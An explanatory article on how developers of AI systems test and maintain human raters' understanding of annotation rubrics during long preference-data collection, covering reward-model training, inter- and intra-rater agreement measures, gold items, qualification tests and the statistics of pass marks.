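# How human raters' understanding of annotation rubrics is tested and maintained during long data collection

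## Raters, rubrics and the data they produce

Developers of AI systems pay people called raters (also "annotators" or "labelers" in the research literature) to judge what those systems write. A rater reads a request and one or more answers to it, applies a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with definitions and examples, and records a judgment. Developers use the judgments to train models toward the answers that raters prefer and to measure whether a new model is better than an old one.

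Developers use human raters because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that people also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So a developer's idea of good behavior reaches the model partly through a rubric that raters have to read and interpret, often for months.

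### The rating task

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, printed the full instructions they gave their 16 raters, all of whom held at least a master's degree. Each rater saw a research question and two machine-written reports answering it, side by side. The rater noted what the question called for, read both reports in full, and then reread them against four criteria: alignment with the information need, usefulness, completeness and coherence. The rater then chose one report, with no ties allowed, and gave the main reason in one to three sentences. If the criteria conflicted, raters followed a priority order, with alignment first and coherence last. Lv and colleagues expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes. At least three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided which report was preferred.

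Other projects ask raters for more than a choice between answers. For the Llama 2 chat models, Meta had raters write a prompt, pick one of two answers and mark how strongly they preferred it, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from Nvidia, used a six-point preference scale, an option for "neither response is valid" and a short written justification. OpenAI went further for InstructGPT, having raters score each answer from 1 to 7, answer yes or no for specific faults such as harmful advice, and then rank four to nine answers from best to worst (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

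### One item, two readings

A small invented rubric shows how much interpretation this work can involve. Suppose a developer gives its raters the following text under the title "Helpful and accurate":

> 1. Helpful: the answer does what the user asked, in enough detail to act on.
> 2. Accurate: the statements in the answer are true.
> 3. If one answer is more helpful and the other more accurate, choose the more accurate one, unless the inaccuracy is minor.

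A user asks how to soft-boil an egg. Answer A gives full instructions: bring the water to a boil, lower the egg in with a spoon, start the timer, take the egg out after six minutes and cool it under the tap. It also gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C instead of 100 °C. Answer B is one sentence: "Boil it for about six minutes." Nothing in B is false, but it doesn't explain when to start timing or that the egg keeps cooking unless it cools quickly.

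A is more helpful and B is more accurate, so the choice depends on what "minor" means in the third rule. One rater uses a strict reading, in which "minor" refers to the size of the error. The boiling point of water is a basic fact and A gets it wrong by ten degrees, which this rater doesn't consider minor, so they pick B. Another rater uses a consequence reading, in which "minor" refers to the error's effects. The error won't affect how anyone's egg cooks, so this rater picks A. Both raters know the rubric and paid attention, yet they record opposite labels. If the developer meant consequences, A is the correct label, and the rater with the strict reading has misread the rule in good faith.

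Yes-or-no boxes would not bring the difference to light. Asked whether answer A contains a false statement, both raters would tick yes.

Real rubrics contain rules much like the third one. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to favor the more truthful and harmless output on most tasks. They were to favor the more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not in a "high stakes" area such as medical or legal advice. Raters had to judge what "much" and "slightly" meant, just as they would with "minor", and OpenAI ended the instructions by telling them to use their best judgment.

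### From a label to a reward model or a score

Say the strict rater's label, B over A, goes into the preference data, the collected records of which output a rater judged better. The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers that raters would be likely to choose. OpenAI and Meta both trained theirs by minimizing, over all the pairs, this quantity:

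loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r(chosen) is the reward model's score for the answer the rater picked, and r(rejected) is its score for the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any difference between two scores into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second.

If the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, it gives a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, that a rater will choose A. If a rater with the consequence reading chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the strict rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training pushes the two scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard, because the model gave this label a lower probability.

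The annotation format can multiply the effect of how a rater reads a rule. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained on all of them except ties, so one reading of one rule can shape dozens of comparisons in a single sitting. Meta added a margin to its training formula, so that the scores of a pair marked "significantly better" had to end up further apart than those of a pair marked "slightly better". The strength of preference a rater records therefore also affects training.

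The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. One stray label among many thousands does little harm, but a rater's reading of the rubric can do more because the rater applies it to every pair of the same sort. If enough raters held the strict reading, the reward model could learn to give lower scores to full answers for harmless slips, and the chat model could learn to keep its answers short.

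In an evaluation, raters' labels directly determine the score, which is usually a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one model's answer to a competitor's. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time (±3 points). If a model tends to write like answer A and its competitor like answer B, a change in how raters interpret "minor" will change the win rate even if neither model changes.

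OpenAI's raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness while labeling the training data, but did the reverse in the final evaluations. Under the training order, answer A wins the egg item however a rater interprets "minor", so a rater who kept using that order in the evaluations would have been applying the earlier instructions correctly. OpenAI disclosed the change, but the papers on GPT-4 and its follow-ups don't mention any order of priority, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published alignment work.

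### Why collection takes months

Developers have to keep collecting labels because training changes how a model writes. Lambert explains that comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, since each model has its own patterns of writing. Meta's team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if the chat model changes and the reward model is not updated. They therefore collected labels in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the chat model before each new round of tuning, and gathered over 1.4 million comparisons in total. For the image tasks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta changed the pool of competing models every week.

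Annotation projects vary widely in length. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes six weeks, the first of which is for further calibration between buyer and supplier. In a longer project, Wang and colleagues started annotation in August 2024 and released their dataset in March 2025, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions working under two contractors.

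Over such a long period, the reading of the rubric that raters learned in the first week becomes harder to apply, partly because the items change. With a weak model, one of the two answers is often plainly bad, and a rater may work for days without having to decide what "minor" means. As the models improve, gross errors should become rarer and more pairs will look like the egg item. Many labels then depend on a clause that hardly mattered during the training session. These pairs are also harder to judge. Meta found that raters agreed less often when the two answers were of similar quality.

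Staff also change during a long collection, and a rater who joins in the third month may learn the rubric from a different trainer and with different examples. Wang and colleagues found that raters at one contractor, Scale AI, mostly recorded clear preferences, while those at the other, Translated, clustered around the middle of the scale. They suggest that the contractors may have trained their raters differently, but note that the prompts may also have differed in difficulty, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

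The rubric itself can also change. The instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* "evolved over the course of the project" as OpenAI's researchers rewrote confusing passages, changed the fields on the form and better understood what they wanted to measure. They dropped a question about whether an output was "potentially harmful" because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

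Labels can shift even when the items, raters and rubric stay the same. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, list tiredness, carelessness and learning through practice among the causes of rater drift, a systematic change over time in how raters apply a rubric. Learning improves a rater's work, but it also makes their later labels inconsistent with their earlier ones.

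### Measuring agreement

Most projects check their raters by measuring how consistently they assign labels. Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters give the same item the same label, and intra-rater agreement is how consistently one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions.

The simplest measure of consistency, whether between two raters or for one rater on two occasions, is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two labels match. The raters who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Figures for one rater on two occasions are harder to find. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chat assistants that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their first choices. They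 favored the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

With so few comparisons, the 68% is uncertain by at least ten points either way. The participants were also choosing which answer to their own questions they would rather receive, without a rubric to keep their judgments consistent. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement between two raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency.

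Percent agreement has a well-known flaw: two raters who toss coins between A and B will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Take two raters who have each labeled the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 chooses A | Rater 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Now suppose each rater kept the same overall proportions but handed out the labels at random. Both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would choose B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, which makes a chance agreement of 0.51. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

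κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49 ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. These two raters agree on three in four pairs, but their kappa is only about 0.5 because chance alone would produce some of that agreement.

When one label is very common, percent agreement can be high even though kappa is 0. Two raters checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they know about a user's preferences. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Percent agreement was 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. This doesn't necessarily mean that either rater made a mistake. But with almost no rejections, we can't tell from the labels whether the two would recognize the same bad pair. The same problem arises with any rule that model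 outputs seldom break.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It extends chance-corrected agreement to any number of raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Published kappa values also depend on whether they were calculated before or after the data was cleaned. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, weighted kappa for helpfulness, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the contractor reviewed the labels and removed the work of raters who were untrusted or kept disagreeing with the others. The successor dataset has a kappa of 0.89, calculated after its makers discarded outlying labels and the most disputed items. A project manager who wants to know how raters interpreted the rubric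 needs the value from before cleaning.

Even that number has a limit, since two raters who share the strict reading will agree on the egg item every time and both be wrong. Anyone who depends on rubric-based labels over a long project also has to ask whether each rater understood the rubric at the start, whether that understanding changes as the work goes on, and, if it does, what restores it.

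## What it means to understand a rubric

A rater understands a rubric if they can apply its criteria to new cases as its authors intend, including borderline cases. The cases have to be new because a rater can memorize the labels of the training examples. Some have to be borderline because almost any reading of a rule gives the right label on an easy case. For example, raters who disagree about what "minor" means in the egg rubric would all reject an answer that told the user to boil the egg for an hour. Understanding is an ability, so a rater who has it can still occasionally record a wrong label.

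Other things are easier to observe than understanding and easy to mistake for it. Both raters of the egg item could recite the third rule word for word. The strict rater would also choose answer B again next month, so repeating one's own labels is weak evidence of understanding. Effort doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people assessing chatbot answers, evaluators grew familiar with the criteria over two rounds but did not necessarily become more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

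Agreement with other raters can't show whose reading of the rubric is the intended one. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer used a different threshold from the other two. The returning pair may have learned the intended threshold in the earlier round or settled on one of their own.

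Testing whether raters understand a rubric as intended requires comparing their scores with those of the people who wrote it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot advice, includes such a comparison. Two lay raters scored 191 items after studying a description of each score and some worked examples and taking a comprehension check. Weighted kappa between the two raters was 0.89, 0.89 and 0.79 on the benchmark's three scales. Between their average and the authors' scores it was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82, and only these values show that the raters applied the rubric as intended. Averaging evens out individual errors, so either rater alone would probably have agreed slightly less with the authors.

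### Four difficult cases

Suppose the developer of the egg rubric meant "minor" to refer to consequences. Two raters who share the strict reading don't understand the rule, however well they agree, and only a comparison with the developer's own labels will reveal their misunderstanding. Bassi and colleagues, whose study is covered under refresher training, also found that agreement did not track correctness.

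A rater who always picks the longer answer will choose A on the egg item, which is the label the developer wants. If the better answer is usually the longer one, this rater will pass a test without understanding the rubric. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* similarly tended to trust answers with more references, whether or not the references were genuine or relevant. A tester can catch such habits with items where the habit and the rubric lead to different choices, such as a long answer with a dangerous error next to a short, correct one.

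Another way to catch raters who don't follow a criterion is to reverse it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sampled 1,000 health conversations, left the answers unchanged and used a language model to rewrite each criterion to mean its opposite. An AI judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. The judge did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, since the paper describes only a qualitative check of them. These results are for an AI judge, but a trainer could give people the same test. A rater who goes by length would pick the longer answer under both versions of the criterion.

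A rater may also understand a rule and reject it. For example, a rater may know that the developer judges whether an error is minor by its consequences, but choose B because they believe no factual error is ever minor. This rater already understands the rule, so another lesson on the meaning of "minor" would teach them nothing. A trainer can recognize the case by asking the rater which answer the developer would choose and which they would choose themselves.

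Milder reluctance may be common. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features. One group of participants only reported whether each feature was present, such as high sugar content in a meal. Another group saw the code and judged whether each item broke it. Each code had 2,000 images or texts, and each group gave 20 judgments on every one.

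Logically, the two methods should find the same violations. But participants who judged violations directly found fewer, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. They tended to give close calls the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because wrongly finding someone guilty can harm them. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so they weren't just noticing a feature and waiving the rule. Because different people did the two tasks, the experiment can't show whether any individual understood a rule but held back from applying it. It suggests, though, that a test should ask raters the question in the same words as the real task.

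The last case is a rater who misses a detail. If answer A is changed so that the user takes the egg out after sixteen minutes, a rater who skims past the number will wrongly prefer it to B. A rater who corrects the label as soon as someone points to the number already understood the rule. They may need more time per item, but they don't need to learn the rubric again. This kind of lapse would go unnoticed on the original egg item, because a rater who overlooked the boiling point would choose A anyway.

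### The argument behind comprehension tests

Projects usually test understanding with gold items, whose correct labels experts have fixed in advance. To conclude from a wrong answer that a rater doesn't understand the rubric, a project has to accept four premises:

1. The rubric has an intended reading.
2. The experts who fixed the labels know that reading.
3. The gold items express it.
4. A wrong answer shows that the rater has misread the rubric.

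A rubric may have no intended reading for a given item if its writers never considered that kind of case. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that guidelines can only approximate a clear judgment on every possible item, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. But a test of raters' understanding needs an intended reading only for the points it covers. A developer who has decided what "minor" means can test raters on it, and can leave undecided points out of the test until someone settles them.

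The experts may not know the intended reading either, since they may work for a contractor and have learned the rubric from the same document as the raters. Even people close to a project can struggle with its categories. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), two postdoctoral researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the categories of the team's own theory. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across four tasks.

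The best approach is to have the people who wrote the rubric label candidate items separately and keep those on which they agree. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* used this method, with its two authors scoring answers without knowing which model had written them. Rubric writers can make mistakes, but they have an authority over what they meant that they wouldn't have over a question of fact.

Gold items can fail to express the intended reading of the rubric in two ways. Some items have more than one defensible label, which is the starting point of both *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A project can drop such an item or accept any of its defensible labels. Other items have one right label that a rater can reach by the wrong rule, which is harder to notice.

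In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) measured how often people reach the same label by different rules. Four annotators worked in pairs on 200 sentences from news articles, using 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair labelled the sentences directly. The other pair never saw the labels and recorded only which guidelines applied, which the researchers later converted into labels. This second pair disagreed about which guidelines applied 115 times, but in 66 of those cases their choices led to the same label, so labels alone would not have shown more than half of their disagreements.

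A tester can therefore ask raters which rule they applied. This takes longer, as the pair choosing guidelines needed about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the pair choosing labels. It may also reveal less under some rubrics than under others. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of flattery by chatbots, compared the rules that trained raters cited by dividing the number both raters cited by the number either cited. Among pairs who gave the same severity score, this overlap was 0.83 on one scale and 0.85 on another. However, the severity score limited which rules a rater could cite, and there were at most seven to choose from, so agreement on the score made agreement on the rules more likely.

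As the difficult cases illustrate, a rater can give a wrong answer because they missed something or reject the rule, so the weakest premise is that a wrong answer shows a misreading. The tester therefore has a reason to ask why the rater gave that answer, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes an orderly way to do this. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. In a second round, they reviewed all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

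If a rater rejects their own earlier explanation, the error was probably a slip. If they stand by it and their colleagues also accept it, the gold label should be rechecked. A tester who has no time to collect explanations can look at which items the rater got wrong. Slips should be scattered across the test, while a misreading should produce errors on items that depend on the same clause.

### Applying a rule or giving a view

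All of this assumes that raters are meant to apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues call such work prescriptive annotation: raters apply the one belief written into the project's guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views and the project records how those views differ. A company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different groups find hateful needs descriptive ones.

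To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
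| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as prescriptive | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but its members agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal views did, so the detailed guidelines must account for most of the prescriptive group's higher agreement. The experiment measured only agreement, so it does not show whether raters interpreted the guidelines as intended.

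A comprehension test scored against expert labels makes sense only for prescriptive work. If the question is whether a rater personally finds a post hateful, experts can't set a correct label in advance. A project can still check that descriptive raters have read the post and know what the options mean, but dismissing everyone who disagreed with the experts would remove the variation the project set out to record.

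Preference data often combines the prescriptive and descriptive paradigms. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT prescribed an order of priorities but also asked raters to use their best judgment, which let in their own views. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets collected without a clear choice between the paradigms neither capture a range of beliefs nor encode one belief consistently. A developer who combines them can test raters on the prescribed priorities but has no basis for failing them on questions left to their judgment.

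Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" more broadly, for any question about whether a feature is present. In this sense, even Röttger's prescriptive question is descriptive, because it asks whether a post meets a definition, not whether it violates a policy.

### Disagreement between raters and within one rater

When raters disagree and no gold label exists, a project may still want to know whether the item is a matter of opinion or simply unclear. Abercrombie and colleagues propose looking at inter-rater and intra-rater agreement together:

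| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater repeats their own labels | Subjective item, differing perspectives | Straightforward item, good quality |
| Raters change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor-quality work | Systematic errors, or values that have changed |

Raters who disagree with each other but each label an item the same way every time probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is more likely to be ambiguous, though they may be careless or have no stable preference.

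In a prescriptive project, the table can mislead. If one rater uses the strict reading of "minor" and another uses the consequence reading, the item falls in the "subjective" cell, although one of them has misread the rule. If both use the strict reading, the item falls in the cell for straightforward, good-quality items.

Abercrombie and colleagues also tested their framework but failed to validate it. They took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, choosing items on which the original annotators had disagreed, and had 16 crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. On average, raters matched one another 66.7% of the time and their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. The researchers' classification of items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward showed no significant relation to either kind of agreement (p = 0.26). The theory may be wrong, or the classification may be unreliable,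 since the two researchers who made it agreed so little. Raters would probably match their own earlier labels more often on items that weren't chosen for disagreement.

Few projects could use the framework even if it worked, because most don't publish the second measure, intra-rater agreement. In September 2022 Abercrombie and colleagues searched the Anthology of the Association for Computational Linguistics, an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, and found 56 that reported it. That is less than 0.07% of the archive, though many of the other papers had no use for the measure. More than half of the 56 dealt with machine translation. Fifteen didn't give enough information to work out how long raters waited before labeling an item again. Most of the others had raters repeat items within the same session, when they might remember their earlier answers.

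### When the rubric is at fault

People who write a rubric can change their minds about its criteria as they use it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organizations from tweets. The practitioners marked outputs good or bad while a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and tried to build automatic checks that matched their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing ones. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

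Two participants began by requiring every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most items were. Another noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike", and began to wonder whether the ban on hashtags covered this. One of the nine participants mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad. Someone looking only at the grades would not have known that this participant had changed their mind.

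The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more practice, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. Later tools are designed on the assumption that criteria depend on the outputs. For example, Attune, the scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives criteria from the outputs instead of asking users to state them in advance.

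Shankar's participants were free to revise their criteria because the criteria were their own. A hired rater who moves from "all" to "most" without telling anyone has departed from the rubric, even if the new rule is better. But the people who wrote the rubric may also change what they intend during a long project, and the gold items from the first month may then test raters on a reading the writers have abandoned.

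One way to tell whether a departure shows a fault in the rubric is to ask whether a careful reader could have reached the intended label from the text and examples alone. The strict egg rater is not at fault, because the wording permits their reading, and the developer should add a definition or an example. Another warning sign is that raters who have never spoken to each other depart from the same clause in the same direction.

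A stronger check is to give the same people a different rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators compare answers on 100 items, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by a model. Their accuracy was 92.0% with the human rubrics and 61.0% with the model's, where guessing would give about 50%. The human rubrics and the correct labels were both part of the benchmark, which may have widened the gap, but the annotators were clearly capable of the task, and someone who saw only the 61% might have wrongly concluded that they needed retraining.

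Discussion among raters can also help show whether a rater or the rubric is at fault. When Ruggeri's second pair talked through their disagreements about guidelines, they settled 72 by adopting one annotator's choice, as one would expect if the other had misapplied a rule. In 25 cases they agreed on a choice that neither had originally made, which may mean that the guidelines were hard to tell apart. The team in the study of mental health stigma revised its guidelines after several rounds of discussion. After rewriting a clause, a team should stop counting earlier wrong answers on it against raters, and must relabel any gold items that depend on that clause.

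## Tests before the work begins

A project can check whether raters understand its rubric before they label any data it will use. In a qualification test, applicants label a set of gold items, and the project admits those who reach the pass mark.

### From instructions to admission

*Easy, Reproducible and Quality-Controlled Data Collection with CROWDAQ* (Ning, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an open-source platform that takes applicants through this process in a fixed order. Applicants first read instructions that define the task, then work through a tutorial of multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations. In one question from an example project on COVID-19 figures in the news, applicants read a sentence about 294 deaths and choose whether to label "294" or "294 deaths" as the quantity. The project's definition calls for the number alone. Common sense would allow either, so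 an applicant who hasn't absorbed the definition has to guess.

The exam uses the same kind of question but doesn't show the answers. Each attempt draws a random subset of the questions, and applicants get a limited number of attempts. Afterwards they learn how many mistakes they made and whether they passed, but not which questions they got wrong. Otherwise they could memorize the corrections, and a pass on the second attempt would be weak evidence of understanding. Ning and colleagues therefore advise project owners to do their teaching in the instructions and tutorial. In their example settings, each attempt has 10 questions drawn from a pool of 20, and applicants have three chances to score above 80%, which means getting at least nine right.

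Applicants who pass can start on the real task. The project owner sees the distribution of scores and the questions applicants miss most often. Those questions can point to a badly explained rule. Another project, or a later phase of the same one, can reuse the exam, so a rater who joins in the third month can face the same standard as one who joined in the first. But the longer an exam stays in use, the more time applicants have to share the answers, so someone has to keep adding questions.

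CROWDAQ's exams are always multiple-choice, whatever the real task, so that a computer can mark them. This is a minor limitation for preference work, where raters choose between answers anyway. But if raters also have to write a justification, the exam doesn't test that part of the job.

### Choosing the items

The easiest questions to write are about the rubric's wording, such as what the third rule of the egg rubric says. Both raters in the egg example would answer this correctly and still record opposite labels. Wording questions are still useful for identifying applicants who haven't read the rubric. An applicant who answers them correctly but fails when applying the rules has probably misread a clause, which the tester can then look for.

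Most of the test should therefore be new cases to judge. A few should be clear-cut, because mistakes on these suggest that the applicant is clicking at random or hasn't understood the task at all. For example, the question might be how to soft-boil an egg, with one good answer and one that explains how to fry it.

Borderline cases show which reading an applicant has adopted. The original egg item does this, but an applicant can easily get one item right by luck, so the tester needs several that depend on the same clause. The right choice should be the fuller answer on some items and the more accurate answer on others. For example, a user asks how to get to the airport, and the fuller answer says the train leaves at 8:05 when it leaves at 8:00. A rater who judges errors by their size may call five minutes minor and choose the fuller answer, while one who judges them by their consequences will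 see that the user would miss the train and choose the accurate answer. The same two raters would make the opposite choices on the egg item, so an applicant who always prefers the fuller answer, or always the more accurate one, will get one of the two items wrong.

Other pairs should include a surface cue that points to the wrong answer, such as greater length, and the test needs enough of them to expose an applicant who relies on the cue. An applicant who always picks the longer answer without reading scores 80% if that answer is correct on 16 of 20 items, but only 50% if it is correct on 10. The tester should balance the correct answer's position on the screen for the same reason.

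When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, the test items should cover the whole scale. Test sets for raters of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, are meant to show that raters can score accurately at every score point, according to *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*. A test for a preference scale likewise needs some pairs that are nearly equal and others that are far apart.

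### What a pass mark lets through

Take a test of 20 items with a pass mark of 16. Suppose a rater has a fixed probability p of getting any item right, which we can call their true accuracy, and that a mistake on one item doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The probability of passing is the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 items right:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 16 to 20

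C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the rater gets right. For a rater with a true accuracy of 0.7, the five terms for k = 16 to 20 are about 0.130, 0.072, 0.028, 0.007 and 0.001, so the rater passes about 24% of the time. A rater with a true accuracy of 0.9 passes about 96% of the time.

Retakes help the weaker rater much more, because the stronger rater's chance of passing was already high. The weaker rater fails one attempt with probability 0.76 and all three independent attempts with probability 0.76³ ≈ 0.44, so they have about a 56% chance of passing within three attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other test lengths, starting with CROWDAQ's example settings and assuming new items at each attempt.

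| Test | Accuracy 0.9, one attempt | Accuracy 0.7, one attempt | Accuracy 0.7, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, at least 9 right | 74% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 items, at least 16 right | 96% | 24% | 56% |
| 40 items, at least 32 right | 98% | 11% | 30% |
| 100 items, at least 80 right | over 99% | 2% | 5% |

A longer test with the same percentage pass mark misjudges both raters less often, because luck affects the score less. Raising the pass mark instead lets fewer weak raters through but fails more strong ones. If the 20-item test required 18 correct answers, the weaker rater would pass about 4% of the time, but the stronger one would fail about a third of the time.

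How much this matters depends on who applies. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have a true accuracy of 0.7 and the other 200 have 0.9. After one attempt at the 20-item test, about 190 of the weaker applicants and 191 of the stronger ones would pass, so half of the admitted raters would be weak even though three quarters of the weaker applicants failed. If applicants had three attempts, more than two thirds of those admitted would be weak. With a single attempt at a 40-item test, the share would be about 31%.

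Using fresh items on a retake stops applicants from passing by remembering the questions, but it also gives a weak applicant a new chance to be lucky. An applicant who would answer 14 of CROWDAQ's 20 questions correctly, and never changes their answers, would score 70% and fail every time if each attempt used all 20. If each attempt instead uses 10 questions drawn at random, the same applicant has a 7% chance of drawing at least nine that they know, and a 20% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

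A project can still use new items for the second attempt and remove much of this luck by adding the scores from both attempts. Suppose an applicant who fails the first 20 items gets 20 new ones and must answer 32 of the 40 correctly. The rater with an accuracy of 0.7 then passes about 26% of the time over both attempts, compared with 42% if the second attempt were scored on its own. The rater with an accuracy of 0.9 still passes 99% of the time.

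These calculations assume that mistakes are scattered at random, which is reasonable for slips but not for misreadings. An applicant who has misread "minor" but understands everything else will score exactly 16 on a 20-item test in which four items depend on that word. They will pass whether they are allowed one attempt or three, and they would also pass a longer test with the same mix of items.

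The remedy is to require a minimum score on each important clause, such as three of those four items. The misreader would then always fail. But about 5% of raters with a true accuracy of 0.9 would also miss the minimum by chance, and more of them would fail if the test applied such a rule to many clauses. A tester can reserve it for the clauses that decide the most labels.

### A short test, then a long one

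Long tests are expensive when most applicants fail. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) gave every applicant a short test and only those who passed a longer one. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to evaluate machine-written summaries. All 200 applicants had already completed more than 1,000 tasks on the site, with an approval rate of at least 99%.

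The applicants studied definitions and examples of six criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then answered yes or no on each criterion for three summaries, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. The last summary came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers. Despite their approval rates, 62 applicants failed it. Only 26 applicants, or 13%, passed the check and made at most one mistake.

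Those 26 could go on to an endurance task, in which they spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the most important information in an article. Seven never started and seven more dropped out, leaving 12 of the original 200. The researchers kept everyone who finished, regardless of the scores they gave, so this stage selected people for endurance.

The 12 remaining workers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.396 on the endurance task. This is low, perhaps partly because a ten-point scale leaves so much room to differ. But three researchers agreed less on the same task, with a kappa that reached only 0.268, compared with 0.55 for the best-matched pair of workers. One of the 12 usually submitted scores in less time than most people would need to read the article. Without this worker, alpha rose to 0.454. This worker had passed the attention check and the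 qualification test, so they could evidently work carefully when they chose to. Hidden gold items during the work would catch such raters better than a harder entrance test.

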